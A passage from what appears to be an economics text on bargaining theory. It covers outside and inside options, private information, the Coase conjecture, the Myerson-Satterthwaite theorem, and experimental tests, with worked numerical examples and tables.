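Suppose player 1 could get 40 units elsewhere and player 2 has no alternative. If Nash's formula uses the 40 units as player 1's disagreement payoff, the players split the 100 units 70:30. But if player 1 can get the 40 units only by choosing to walk out, two equally patient players who make rapid offers split them 50:50, as if the alternative did not exist. The disagreement point therefore depends on the rules for ending the talks as well as on what the players could get elsewhere.

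### Three ways of failing to agree

In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways in which talks can fail:

- A player chooses to leave and takes its outside option.
- A chance event ends the talks, and each player receives a breakdown payoff.
- The players go on refusing each other's offers for ever and get only what they receive in the meantime.

An outside option can be worth quite different amounts depending on whether a seller chooses to leave or the deal collapses. A seller who leaves by choice can line up another buyer first, whereas a seller whose buyer suddenly loses a mortgage has to take whatever is available that week.

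Under the earlier rule for rapid offers, the disagreement point is what the players would get if they refused every offer. Chance breakdowns and payments received during the talks affect this point, but outside options don't. An outside option only sets a minimum its owner will accept.

### When the threat to leave is empty

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton derived this result by changing the alternating-offers game so that a player can leave immediately after refusing an offer instead of making a counteroffer.

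Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and only player 1 has an outside option. When player 2 makes an offer, player 1 can accept it, leave, or wait one period and propose a division that gives player 1 x. Waiting is worth 0.9x today, so player 2 has to offer the larger of 0.9x and the value of the outside option.

Without the option, x is 52.6 and player 2 offers 47.4. An option worth 40 changes nothing. After refusing an offer, player 1 would rather wait than leave, so player 2 can ignore any threat to walk out.

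An option worth 60 does make a difference, because player 1 would leave if offered only 47.4. Player 2 therefore offers 60 and keeps 40. If player 1 proposes first, it needs to offer player 2 only 0.9 × 40 = 36, and keeps 64. As the time between offers shrinks, player 1 gets 60 whoever proposes first, and an option has to be worth more than 50 to have any effect.

Player 1 can't use the option to get more than 60 when offers are rapid. Once player 2 has offered 60, player 1 gains nothing by leaving, so a threat to leave unless player 2 offers 61 is empty too.

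Economists call this the outside option principle. Muthoo applies it to Aruna's house, which Mohan would buy for £60,000 if there were no other buyer. A firm offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't raise the price. An offer of £65,000 does raise it, but Mohan only has to match that offer or beat it by a penny.

How much an option helps depends on what its owner would get without it. In the earlier example with discount rates of 0.105 and 0.223, the patient player already gets 67.9 units, so an option worth 60 does not help. The impatient player gets 32.1, and an option worth 40 would raise that to 40. If both players' options are worth more than they would get by bargaining, the options add up to more than 100 and the players are better off not making a deal.

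### The same payment after a chance breakdown

Now suppose player 1 can't choose to leave, but would receive 40 units if a chance event ended the talks. This involves no threat, because player 1 doesn't decide whether the talks end. If the players care much more about this risk than about delay, the 40 units count as player 1's disagreement payoff, as in the earlier breakdown game, and player 1 gets 70 units.

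The table compares the two rules for equally patient players who make rapid offers.

| What player 1 could get elsewhere | Player 1 receives if it can choose to leave | Player 1 receives if only chance can end the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 |

An economist who mistook an outside option for a breakdown payoff would always overestimate player 1's amount. The error is largest, at 25 units, when the option is worth half the total.

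The distinction can matter for policy. Muthoo imagines a thief who has stolen a million dollars and bargains over a bribe with the corruptible policeman who caught him. If the policeman reports the theft, the thief has to return the money and pay a penalty, but the policeman gets nothing, so his threat to report isn't credible. The two therefore split the money equally, however large the penalty is. Muthoo concludes that penalties don't deter crime when the police are open to bribery.

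That conclusion holds only if there is no risk that the negotiation breaks down by chance. Muthoo mentions in the same article that an honest policeman might turn up during such a negotiation. Suppose this risk is the main pressure to settle, the stolen money is 100 units and the penalty is equivalent to 40. The disagreement payoffs are then −40 for the thief and 0 for the policeman, so the surplus is 140. Each gains 70, so the thief pays a bribe of 70 and keeps 30. A penalty of 100 would leave the thief with nothing, so it could deter the theft after all.

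### Leaving after one's own offer is refused

In the game described so far, a player can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, which gives that side a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues think this rule captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. Shaked studied a different rule, under which a player can also leave after the other side refuses the player's offer. He had in mind markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone, so a trader can present an offer as final and hang up if it is refused.

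With this rule there can be many equilibria. Suppose player 1's option is worth 60, player 2 has none and both discount factors are 0.9. In one equilibrium, player 1 demands all 100 units and leaves if player 2 refuses. Player 2 would also get nothing by refusing, so it may as well accept. Player 1's threat to leave is credible because both players expect player 2 to offer 66.7 in the next period if player 1 stays. That offer is worth 60 today, no more than leaving.

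In another equilibrium, player 2 expects player 1 to bluff most of the time. If player 2 refuses, player 1 stays with 86 per cent probability, and player 2 then keeps 33.3 in the next period. Refusing is therefore worth 0.86 × 0.9 × 33.3, or about 26 units, so player 1 can demand only 74. Every demand between 74 and 100 can also be an equilibrium, depending on how seriously the players take the threat. An option worth 40 would still have no effect, because player 1 gets at least 42.6 by staying.

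Binmore and colleagues use Shaked's result to warn that a small change in the rules for leaving can greatly change the outcome. They also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in 1988, although the two models are not strictly comparable.

### What the parties receive while they disagree

An inside option is what a player receives in each period before the parties settle. Aruna, for example, has the use of her house until she sells it. The more she enjoys living there, the less she minds waiting, and the better the price she can get.

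Inside options belong in the disagreement point because the players receive them without carrying out a threat. Suppose a firm and its workers are dividing 100 units a day. During a strike, a strike fund pays the workers 20 a day and the firm earns 10 a day by selling its inventory. Agreement creates a surplus of 70 a day, and if both sides are equally patient, the workers get 20 + 35 = 55 and the firm gets 45. If the strike fund paid 40 a day instead, the workers would get 65.

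Other jobs paying 50 a day would not affect the original settlement of 55, since the workers wouldn't leave for them. Jobs paying 60 would raise the settlement to 60, and small changes in the strike fund would no longer affect it.

Muthoo describes a marriage in the same terms. Each partner's outside option is life after divorce, and the inside option is an uncooperative marriage with arguments and neglected chores. If divorce is unattractive to both, the partner who suffers less from the arguments gets the better deal. If one partner would do well enough after a divorce, that prospect alone determines how they divide the gains from the marriage.

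Governments that want to strengthen married women's bargaining position can therefore improve either their outside options or their inside options. Better job opportunities make it easier for a woman to leave, but Muthoo warns that improving outside options too much leads to more divorces. State child care would improve her inside option because she would depend less on her husband's co-operation during a dispute. To lower the divorce rate as well, Muthoo suggests combining state child care with making divorce somewhat more painful.

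The inside options in these examples are fixed, but in practice the parties may choose them, as when a union decides each day whether to strike. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, study games in which the players make such a choice after every refused offer. These games usually have many equilibria, and in some of them the players settle late or never, even though they are fully informed.

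Suppose an expired contract still pays workers 40 of the 100 units a day until the parties sign a new one, and a strike leaves both sides with nothing. If the union never strikes, the inside options are 40 for the union and 60 for the firm, which add up to 100, so the firm has no reason to offer more than 40. If the union strikes after every refusal, both inside options are zero and two equally patient sides settle at 50. The union gives up 40 a day by striking, but this can be worthwhile if both sides expect that a union that fails to strike will get only 40 from then on. The wage therefore depends partly on what the parties expect of each other, as in Shaked's game.

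### Laboratory tests

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared their outside option principle with the usual practice of using the outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. When one player has an option worth 60 of 100 units, the principle predicts that this player gets 60, while the usual practice predicts 80. In the experiment, the principle predicted well compared with the usual practice.

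Small options are a weaker test of the principle than large ones. When an option is worth less than half the money, the principle predicts a roughly equal split, which people also tend to choose because it looks fair. Players might therefore ignore a small option without realizing that the threat to leave is empty.

Binmore, Morgan and colleagues compared voluntary and forced breakdowns in bargaining in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (1991). According to Zwick and Mak, Binmore and his colleagues think that people start from a rule of thumb, such as equal division, and give it up once they understand their strategic position. Some then describe their new behaviour as fair.

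Other experiments fit the principle less well. In Weg and Zwick's fixed-cost games, described in the previous section, low-cost players demanded less when the other side could quit, even though quitting paid nothing.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied five features of an alternating-offers game, including the second player's outside option and whether a player could leave unilaterally. The 32 combinations gave 16 different predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, report that outcomes moved in the predicted direction, but by only 48 to 88 per cent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

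Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment on disagreement payoffs, the payments that players receive if they fail to agree. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 participants bargained in pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, they spent five minutes turning letters into numbers using a key, and each word a participant completed added 15 pence to their disagreement payoff. In some pairs, both players then made one demand at the same time, while other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers freely.

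Pairs who ran out of time automatically received their disagreement payoffs, so Nash's formula is the natural benchmark. Under the formula, if one player's disagreement payoff rises by 10 per cent of the total and the other's falls by the same amount, the first player's share should rise by 10 percentage points. The table shows how far the agreed shares actually moved.

| Bargaining procedure | Both disagreement payoffs below half | One disagreement payoff above half |
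|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 2.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Two minutes of free offers | 6.8 points | 8.7 points |

Only the last figure, 8.7, was statistically compatible with the predicted 10. Players' tendency to split equally probably explains much of the difference. With free offers, 42 per cent of agreements were exactly equal when both payoffs were below half, but only 8 per cent were equal when one player would have lost money by accepting half.

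People here responded less to a small disagreement payoff than to a large one, even though Nash's formula predicts the same response to both. The outside option principle predicts no response to small options, so a weak response that comes from a preference for equal splits can look like strategic reasoning about empty threats.

Face-to-face bargaining may strengthen that preference. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, one player would have received about 80 per cent of the money without an agreement, yet many pairs shared it equally. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that the players met in person and had to sign a joint record of their agreement.

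### Unemployment benefits and Austrian wages

Economists often treat unemployment as the worker's disagreement point in wage negotiations. If a worker produces 100 units and unemployment is worth 40, the symmetric Nash solution gives a wage of 70. Raising the value of unemployment to 50 raises the wage to 75. Under the outside option principle, the wage is 50 in both cases, because a worker who can earn 50 has no reason to prefer unemployment.

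In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) tested whether wages respond in this way. They measured how employed workers' wages changed when four large reforms in Austria changed the unemployment benefits those workers could claim.

The Nash model predicts that wages will rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. Jäger and colleagues estimated a rise of less than one cent, and their data rule out a rise of more than three. They found the same among low-wage workers, workers likely to be unemployed for a long time, and people hired out of unemployment.

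A high bargaining weight for workers would not plausibly explain a wage rise of three cents or less per extra dollar of benefits. In the simplest Nash model, each extra dollar of benefits raises the wage by one dollar times the employer's weight, so workers would need a weight of at least 0.97 and would receive almost the whole surplus.

The outside option principle fits the result, but so do several other explanations. Firms may not bargain individually, and may instead pay everyone in the same post the same wage or follow a scale agreed with a union. Workers may not know how much they could claim. An employed worker's alternative may be another job, in which case benefits would hardly affect their bargaining position. This last explanation works less well for people hired out of unemployment, but a fixed pay scale could explain their wages too. Jäger and colleagues conclude more generally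 that their evidence supports models in which the value of being out of work has little influence on wages.

Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom had proposed such a model in 2008, in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*. Once an employer has found a suitable applicant, both gain by agreeing, so neither can credibly threaten to end the talks and look for someone else. But they can credibly threaten to delay, so the wage depends mainly on what delay costs each of them. Hall and Milgrom wanted to explain why unemployment rises so much in recessions. In their model, a worse job market weakens workers' outside options but lowers wages only a little, so employers hire less.

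Their model also includes a small chance that the talks break down, which gives the job market some influence. If the breakdown rate is a tenth of the players' common discount rate, for example, a breakdown payoff of 40 raises player 1's amount only from 50 to 51.8.

The Austrian results fit this account well for people who already have jobs, since they would not normally collect unemployment benefits during a pay dispute. The results fit less well for people hired out of unemployment. An applicant who keeps receiving benefits while negotiating has a better inside option when benefits rise, so by the same reasoning the wage should rise by about half as much as the benefits. Jäger and colleagues found almost no rise for this group. Applicants may expect to lose their benefits if they turn down a job, or employers may simply set the wage with little bargaining.

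## How private information divides the gains and destroys some of them

In the models so far, each player knows what an agreement is worth to the other. Real bargainers often know only what it is worth to themselves, and they have a reason to misstate it. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 faces a buyer whose value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the buyer knows that value. Every sale would produce a gain, and the average gain would be 50.

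If the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. This is largest at a price of 50, where the seller sells half the time and expects 25. Buyers who accept have an average value of 75 and gain 25 on average, so the buyer expects 12.5 before learning the value. The remaining 12.5 of the possible gains is lost because a buyer with a value below 50 refuses, even though both sides would gain from a sale at a lower price.

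If the buyer makes the single offer, it can offer almost nothing and the seller will accept. The buyer's expected gain is then 50, and none of the gains from trade are lost.

| Procedure | Buyer's value | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the only offer | Known to both | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller makes the only offer | Private | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Buyer makes the only offer | Known to both | 0 | 50 | 0 |
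| Buyer makes the only offer | Private | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Equal division | Known to both | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The effect of private information therefore depends on the procedure. When the seller makes the offer, it loses 25 by not knowing the buyer's value, and the buyer gains only half of that. When the buyer makes the offer, the seller's ignorance is harmless because the seller doesn't have to choose a price.

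Private information can hurt the player who has it. Suppose the players would have divided the gain equally if the seller had known the buyer's value. A buyer with a value of 80 would then have paid 40 instead of 50, and a buyer with a value of 40 would have paid 20 instead of getting no deal.

### Screening by falling prices

If a buyer refuses a price of 50, the seller knows that the buyer's value is below 50 and would like to try again at a lower price. But a buyer who expects a lower price may refuse the first one.

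Suppose the seller can make two offers and both players have a discount factor of 0.9. Let k be the highest value at which the buyer refuses the first price. The seller then asks k/2 in the second round, for the same reason that it asked 50 before. A buyer with value k must be indifferent between the two prices, so

k − p = 0.9 × (k − k/2)

and the first price p is 0.55k. The seller does best when k is 84.6, which means asking 46.5 and then 42.3. It expects 23.3, less than the 25 it expected from a single offer. The second chance hurts the seller because it can't convince the buyer that it won't use it.

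Economists call this use of falling prices "screening." It separates buyers by value because high-value buyers lose more by waiting. At a given price, waiting one round reduces a buyer's gain by a tenth, and that gain is larger when the buyer's value is higher.

In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000), Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere describe an equilibrium for the same game without a last round. The seller always asks s/(1 + s) times the highest value the buyer might still have, where s is the square root of 1 − δ and δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, the prices are 24.0, 18.3, 13.9 and so on. The next table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year.

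| Seller's offers | Opening price | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One only | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Every year | 23.6 | 11.8 | 32.3 | 5.9 |
| Every week | 4.2 | 2.1 | 46.9 | 1.0 |
| Every day | 1.6 | 0.8 | 48.8 | 0.4 |

### The Coase conjecture

The seller makes every offer in this game, yet with daily offers it gets almost nothing. The economist Ronald Coase predicted this in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good, and the prediction is now called the Coase conjecture. The monopolist competes with the lower prices it will charge later, so it loses its monopoly power if it can change its price quickly.

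William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz explain the reasoning in a chapter of *Bargaining*, edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman (2022). Suppose that buyers would accept prices well above the seller's cost, and that those who valued the good more would accept higher prices. A seller who could make offers very rapidly would run through all these prices almost at once to collect the money sooner. But then no buyer would accept a high price, because a low one would follow moments later. The price buyers will accept therefore falls to the lowest value a buyer could place on the good.

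The case for the conjecture is strongest when the buyer's lowest possible value is clearly above the seller's cost. Suppose the value is either 100 or 40, with equal probability. A seller who can make only one offer would ask 100 and expect 50. With repeated offers and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller asks 46 and then, if refused, 40. The high-value buyer accepts 46 because the gain of 54 equals 0.9 × 60, the present value of waiting to buy at 40. The seller expects 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 41. As the offers come faster, the opening price approaches 40 in every equilibrium.

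When the buyer's value can be as low as the seller's cost, the result also requires assuming stationarity, which means that the prices a buyer will accept don't depend on the seller's earlier prices. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere found that without this assumption, there are equilibria in which the seller opens near 50 and lowers the price extremely slowly. If the seller cut the price faster, buyers would expect the Coase prices from then on, so the seller has a reason not to. The seller's expected payoff can therefore be close to 25 even with very rapid offers. Ausubel and colleagues think it would be wrong to assume these equilibria away.

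Events outside the negotiation can also protect the seller. Fuchs and Skrzypacz consider a deadline at which the seller makes a last offer. If waiting until then reduces the value of a payment by 5 per cent, a seller facing a buyer whose value lies between 0 and 100 can expect 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 by waiting and asking 50. With rapid offers, the seller's equilibrium payoff is exactly this amount. The opening price is 47.5, the price falls gradually, and many agreements come at the deadline.

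In another of their models, rival buyers and sellers may arrive during the talks. A rival buyer values the object as much as the present buyer does, so the two bid the price up to that value. A rival seller drives the price down to cost. If rival buyers arrive once a year on average, no rival sellers arrive and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the buyer pays 91 per cent of the object's value. If rival sellers also arrive once a year on average, the buyer pays 48 per cent.

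The conjecture also assumes that one side's private information doesn't change what the object is worth to the other. This can fail when the seller of a used car knows its quality and the buyer doesn't. Suppose the car is worth s to the seller and 1.5s to the buyer, where s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer offers a price p, only sellers with s below p will accept. Their cars are worth 0.75p to the buyer on average, so the buyer expects to lose money at any price and no sale takes place, even though every sale would produce a gain.

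George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 for markets with a single price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other bargaining procedure would do better in this example. In less extreme cases some cars sell, but sellers of good cars may have to hold out for a long time to show that their cars are good, even when offers follow one another quickly.

### Letting the informed buyer make offers

When the seller knows the buyer's value, rapid alternating offers lead to an equal split, so a buyer who values the good at 80 pays 40. If only the buyer knows the value, he can expect a much lower price soon by making no serious offers. A serious offer would reveal a high value, and the seller would then hold out for about half of it.

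Ausubel and Deneckere proved this for stationary equilibria with some further restrictions. If the buyer's values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the buyer never makes a serious offer once the discount factor exceeds 0.84. The alternating-offers game then works much like a game in which only the seller makes offers, half as often, and a buyer with a value of 80 pays close to nothing.

Other equilibria exist because the theorist has to specify what the seller believes after an unexpected offer. If the seller would treat any such offer as a sign that the buyer values the good highly, the buyer may avoid making one, so many different outcomes can be equilibria.

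### Delay as a signal

A buyer with a low value would like to prove it, but a high-value buyer could make the same claim. Waiting can be more convincing because a high-value buyer loses more from delay. Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied this in 1987 with a version of alternating offers in which a player who refuses an offer chooses how long to wait before making a counteroffer. The other player can't make a new offer in the meantime.

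Suppose again that the buyer's value is 100 or 40, and that the shortest possible wait is negligible. If the seller thinks the high value is likely enough, it asks 50, which is what a buyer known to have a value of 100 would pay. The high-value buyer accepts. The low-value buyer refuses, waits, and then offers 20, half of its value. The wait has to be long enough that the high-value buyer wouldn't copy it. If D is the value today of one unit received after the wait, then

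100 − 50 = D × (100 − 20)

so D is 0.625. If each day's delay costs 1 per cent, the low-value buyer has to wait 47 days. The wait destroys 37.5 per cent of the gain from trading with that buyer.

This model's weakness is that it assumes the buyer cannot hear offers during the wait. Once the buyer chooses a long wait, the seller knows that the buyer's value is 40, and both would gain by settling at 20 immediately. But if the seller could make that offer, a high-value buyer would also pretend to start a long wait, so choosing one would no longer show that the value is 40.

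Peter Cramton extended the model in 1992 to cases where both players have private values. Each waits for the other to make the first serious offer. The players with the most to gain make offers early, so a long silence makes each side more pessimistic about the other's value. Once one player reveals its value by making an offer, the other can accept or wait longer to show that its position is strong.

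If delay costs every player a fixed amount per round, a buyer who values the good at 100 loses no more by waiting than a buyer who values it at 40, so players can't infer each other's values from delay. In Perry's 1986 model, which has such costs, any trade takes place in the first round.

### Being thought patient

A player may also have private information about its patience. In the earlier alternating-offers example, an impatient player 2 with a discount factor of 0.8 could gain 18.8 units by convincing player 1 that it is patient, with a factor of 0.9.

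In 1985, Rubinstein studied bargaining in which player 1 does not know whether player 2 is patient. If player 1 thinks it sufficiently likely that player 2 is patient, player 1 offers what a patient player would accept, and an impatient player 2 accepts the same amount. Otherwise, player 1 offers less. An impatient player 2 accepts this lower offer, while a patient one refuses it and makes a counteroffer. Rubinstein had to restrict what player 1 could believe after unexpected offers, because the game otherwise has many equilibria.

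Uncertainty about patience doesn't have to destroy any of the gains. Ausubel and colleagues point out that if the players know each other's values, they can trade immediately at a price between those values. Such a price exists however patient each player is. When the values are private, the players may not know whether any price would suit both.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Now suppose the seller also has a private value for the object, which it gives up by selling. An efficient procedure would lead to a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, and never otherwise. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve this under the following conditions:

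- The two values are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- The players don't mind risk, and they value money linearly.
- Each player can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

The theorem covers every set of rules, including ones no one has thought of yet, because its proof uses a result called the revelation principle. For any set of rules, a go-between could ask both players for their values and then play the game for them using their equilibrium strategies. Neither player would gain by lying to the go-between, since lying would amount to using a strategy that does no better in the original game. So the proof only has to check schemes in which the players report their values and can't gain by lying.

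One efficient scheme of this kind charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. If the seller's value is 30 and the buyer's is 70, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 70. A player's report affects only whether a sale happens, so lying can only prevent a trade that would benefit the player or cause one that would hurt them. But each player gains 40, which is the whole surplus, so someone else has to supply the 40 difference between the two payments. If both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average surplus is 16.7, and so is the average subsidy.

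The scheme could charge the players fees to cover this cost. A fee doesn't affect a player's incentive to report honestly as long as it doesn't depend on that player's own report. But a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 100 can't expect to gain anything from trade, so they would refuse to pay, and the fees must therefore be zero.

Other efficient schemes have the same problem. For honesty to be a player's best strategy, the player's expected gain has to change with their value at a rate that depends only on their chance of trading. That chance is the same in all efficient schemes, so a player's expected gain can differ between them only by a fixed fee. When the ranges overlap only in part, some fees are possible, but Myerson and Satterthwaite show that they never cover the whole cost.

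The theorem also applies to long negotiations in which both players have the same discount rate. A late sale then loses part of the gains from trade, much like a sale that happens with probability below one.

Several of the conditions matter. If the buyer's lowest value is above the seller's highest, a fixed price between the two always produces an efficient sale. A fixed price can also work when each player's value is limited to a few possible numbers. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces a sale exactly when there is something to gain. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that players value money linearly, and find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the players' utilities too strongly.

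How ownership is divided also matters. In 1987 Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied partners who jointly own an asset and want to transfer it to whoever values it most. Two partners whose values are spread evenly over the same range can do this efficiently if neither owns more than 78.9 per cent. A partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to misstate the asset's value, because overstating it would help a seller but hurt a buyer.

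Competition reduces the loss quickly. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a single price that balances supply and demand, the inefficiency is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of traders, so ten times as many traders would cut it to about a hundredth.

### The sealed-bid double auction

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) examines how much of the surplus, if not all of it, two players can realise under a simple procedure. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between them. Otherwise they don't trade.

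Suppose both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s and a buyer with value b name the prices

seller: ⅔s + 25

buyer: ⅔b + 8⅓

A seller who values the good at 30 asks 45, and a buyer who values it at 60 bids 48.3. They trade at 46.7. If the buyer values it at only 50, the bid is 41.7, so they fail to trade and lose a gain of 20.

The seller asks for more than its value because a higher asking price can raise the sale price, but it also risks losing the sale. The buyer's bids are spread evenly from 8.3 to 75. If a seller with a value of 30 raises its asking price slightly above 45, it receives half of the increase whenever the bid exceeds the new asking price, which covers a range of about 30 units. It loses a gain of about 15 whenever the bid falls between 45 and the new asking price. Half of 30 is 15, so the effects cancel, and the seller can't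 do better than asking 45.

The players trade only if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, so b must exceed s by at least 25. This happens 28 per cent of the time, although trade would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. The trades they miss would have brought only small gains, so they still realise 14.1 of the possible 16.7 units, or 84 per cent. Each player's expected gain is about 7 units.

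Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can do better on average with these values. Under any rules that satisfy their conditions, the average gain in the trades that take place must be at least 50. If the players made every worthwhile trade, the average would be only 33.3. Leaving out trades with a gain below 25 raises it to exactly 50.

The same auction has worse equilibria. For example, each player might name 50 if it is willing to trade at that price, and otherwise name a price that rules out a sale. Neither can gain by naming a different price. They trade only when the seller's value is below 50 and the buyer's is above it, and realise 75 per cent of the possible surplus. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found more generally that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information destroys at most half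 of the possible gains.

Even the best equilibrium requires the players to give up gains they know about. In 22 per cent of cases, the players learn from the two prices that a sale would produce a gain of less than 25, and the rules then forbid it. They would want to try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would bid less generously in the first round, as in the seller's game with two offers.

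Repeated offers don't necessarily make the result worse. Ausubel and Deneckere showed that when only the seller makes offers, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the 84 per cent. In some others, the chance of trade approaches zero as offers become more rapid. By the Coase argument, a low-cost seller that revealed its cost would get almost nothing, so it has a strong reason to imitate a high-cost seller. Imitation is unprofitable only if high-cost sellers wait an extremely long time to trade.

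### Harsanyi and Selten's solution

With so many possible outcomes, a formula like Nash's would be useful. Harsanyi and Selten (1972) proposed one in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. In their model, each player has several possible types, one for each thing the player might privately know. For instance, a buyer who might value an object at either 100 or 40 has two possible types. Each player knows its own type, and both know the probability distribution of the types. The players' payoffs if they don't agree are fixed.

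Harsanyi and Selten first modelled the bargaining as an explicit game and kept only equilibria with certain stability properties. They then used axioms to choose among the payoffs from these equilibria and mixtures of them. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), most of the axioms are versions of Nash's, but two are new and concern the types. One of these requires that the solution stay the same when a type is split into two identical types.

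When the types are independent, the solution maximises a product with one term for each type. The term is the type's expected gain, raised to the power of its probability. If the buyer's value is 100 or 40 with equal probability and they trade at a price p, the product is

p × √(100 − p) × √(40 − p)

Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value a good at 100 or at 40, only the buyer knows which, and the good is worth nothing to the seller. Nash's solution can be extended to this case by maximizing the seller's gain times the square root of the product of the two buyer types' gains. This quantity is largest when the price is 25 for both types. Charging them different prices, or making a sale to the low-value buyer less likely, would not raise it. The seller receives 25, compared with an average of 35 if it knew the buyer's value and they split the gain equally. Compared with that equal split,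 the high-value buyer gains 75 instead of 50, and the low-value buyer gains 15 instead of 20.

The next table compares this price with the results of the explicit games when offers are rapid. For alternating offers with a private value, it uses the equilibrium that Ausubel and Deneckere consider most plausible.

| Procedure | Buyer's value | Price if the value is 100 | Price if the value is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
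| Alternating offers | Known to both | 50 | 20 |
| Seller makes all offers | Private | 40 | 40 |
| Alternating offers | Private | 20 | 20 |
| Buyer makes all offers | Private | 0 | 0 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's solution | Private | 25 | 25 |

The solution gives the same answer for all three procedures with a private value, and that answer doesn't match the outcome of any of them. This is one reason it hasn't replaced the explicit games. The effects of private information depend so much on the procedure that a formula that ignores the procedure leaves out much of what an economist would want to know.

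van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, raise another objection. Suppose two players divide 100 units, player 2 gets nothing without an agreement, and player 1 gets either 10 or 30, which only player 1 knows. If both knew the amount, Nash's solution would give player 1 either 55 or 65. But if they always reach an agreement, player 1 must expect the same share in both cases. Otherwise player 1 would always claim to have whichever payoff brought the larger share.

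A solution can respond to a disagreement payoff that only one player knows only if the players sometimes fail to agree. Harsanyi and Selten's solution generally does respond to it, and so wastes some of the surplus. Van Damme and Lang argue that players who could renegotiate would not accept this waste, because they would know that both could gain by changing the outcome afterwards. Their result also qualifies the common advice that negotiators should improve their fallback, since a better fallback may not bring better terms if the other side can't verify it.

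They also doubt the axiom about splitting types. In one of their examples, two types have identical tastes and beliefs but act separately, and the outcome depends on whether the two players' types match. Splitting one type into two can therefore create new possible outcomes, even though it adds no information about what anyone wants.

Theorists don't agree on a single extension of Nash's solution either. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived a different one from three other axioms. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, have since shown that, under mild conditions, the efficient outcomes a two-stage bargaining game approaches as bargaining frictions vanish belong to Myerson's solution. But the game applies only when the private information becomes public or verifiable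 by the time the players carry out the agreement, so that the terms can depend on it. A buyer's private value for a house would usually remain unverifiable.

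## What experiments and markets show about private information

The Nash solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. To test this directly, an experimenter has to keep both fixed and change only what the players know. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf found a way to do this in 1979. In their game, two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, which might be $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. A player who doesn't win gets nothing, and both get nothing if they fail to agree in time.

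Tickets remove the need to guess how much the players dislike risk. Each player wins either the prize or nothing, so on a scale from 0 to 1, 40 of the 100 tickets have a utility of 0.4 even for a very cautious player. The feasible set is therefore the same triangle as when two players with linear utility divide 100 units of money, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). A larger prize changes only the unit of that player's utility, so Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are.

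Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, point out that every solution based only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, including Nash's, predicts the same outcome whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

In the experiment, players typed messages and proposals at separate computer terminals without knowing who their opponent was. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each player knew only their own. Everyone played four games against different opponents. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports the results as average differences, which the table converts into divisions of the 100 tickets.

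| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 may receive | Both prizes known to both | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 51 : 49 | 49 : 51 |
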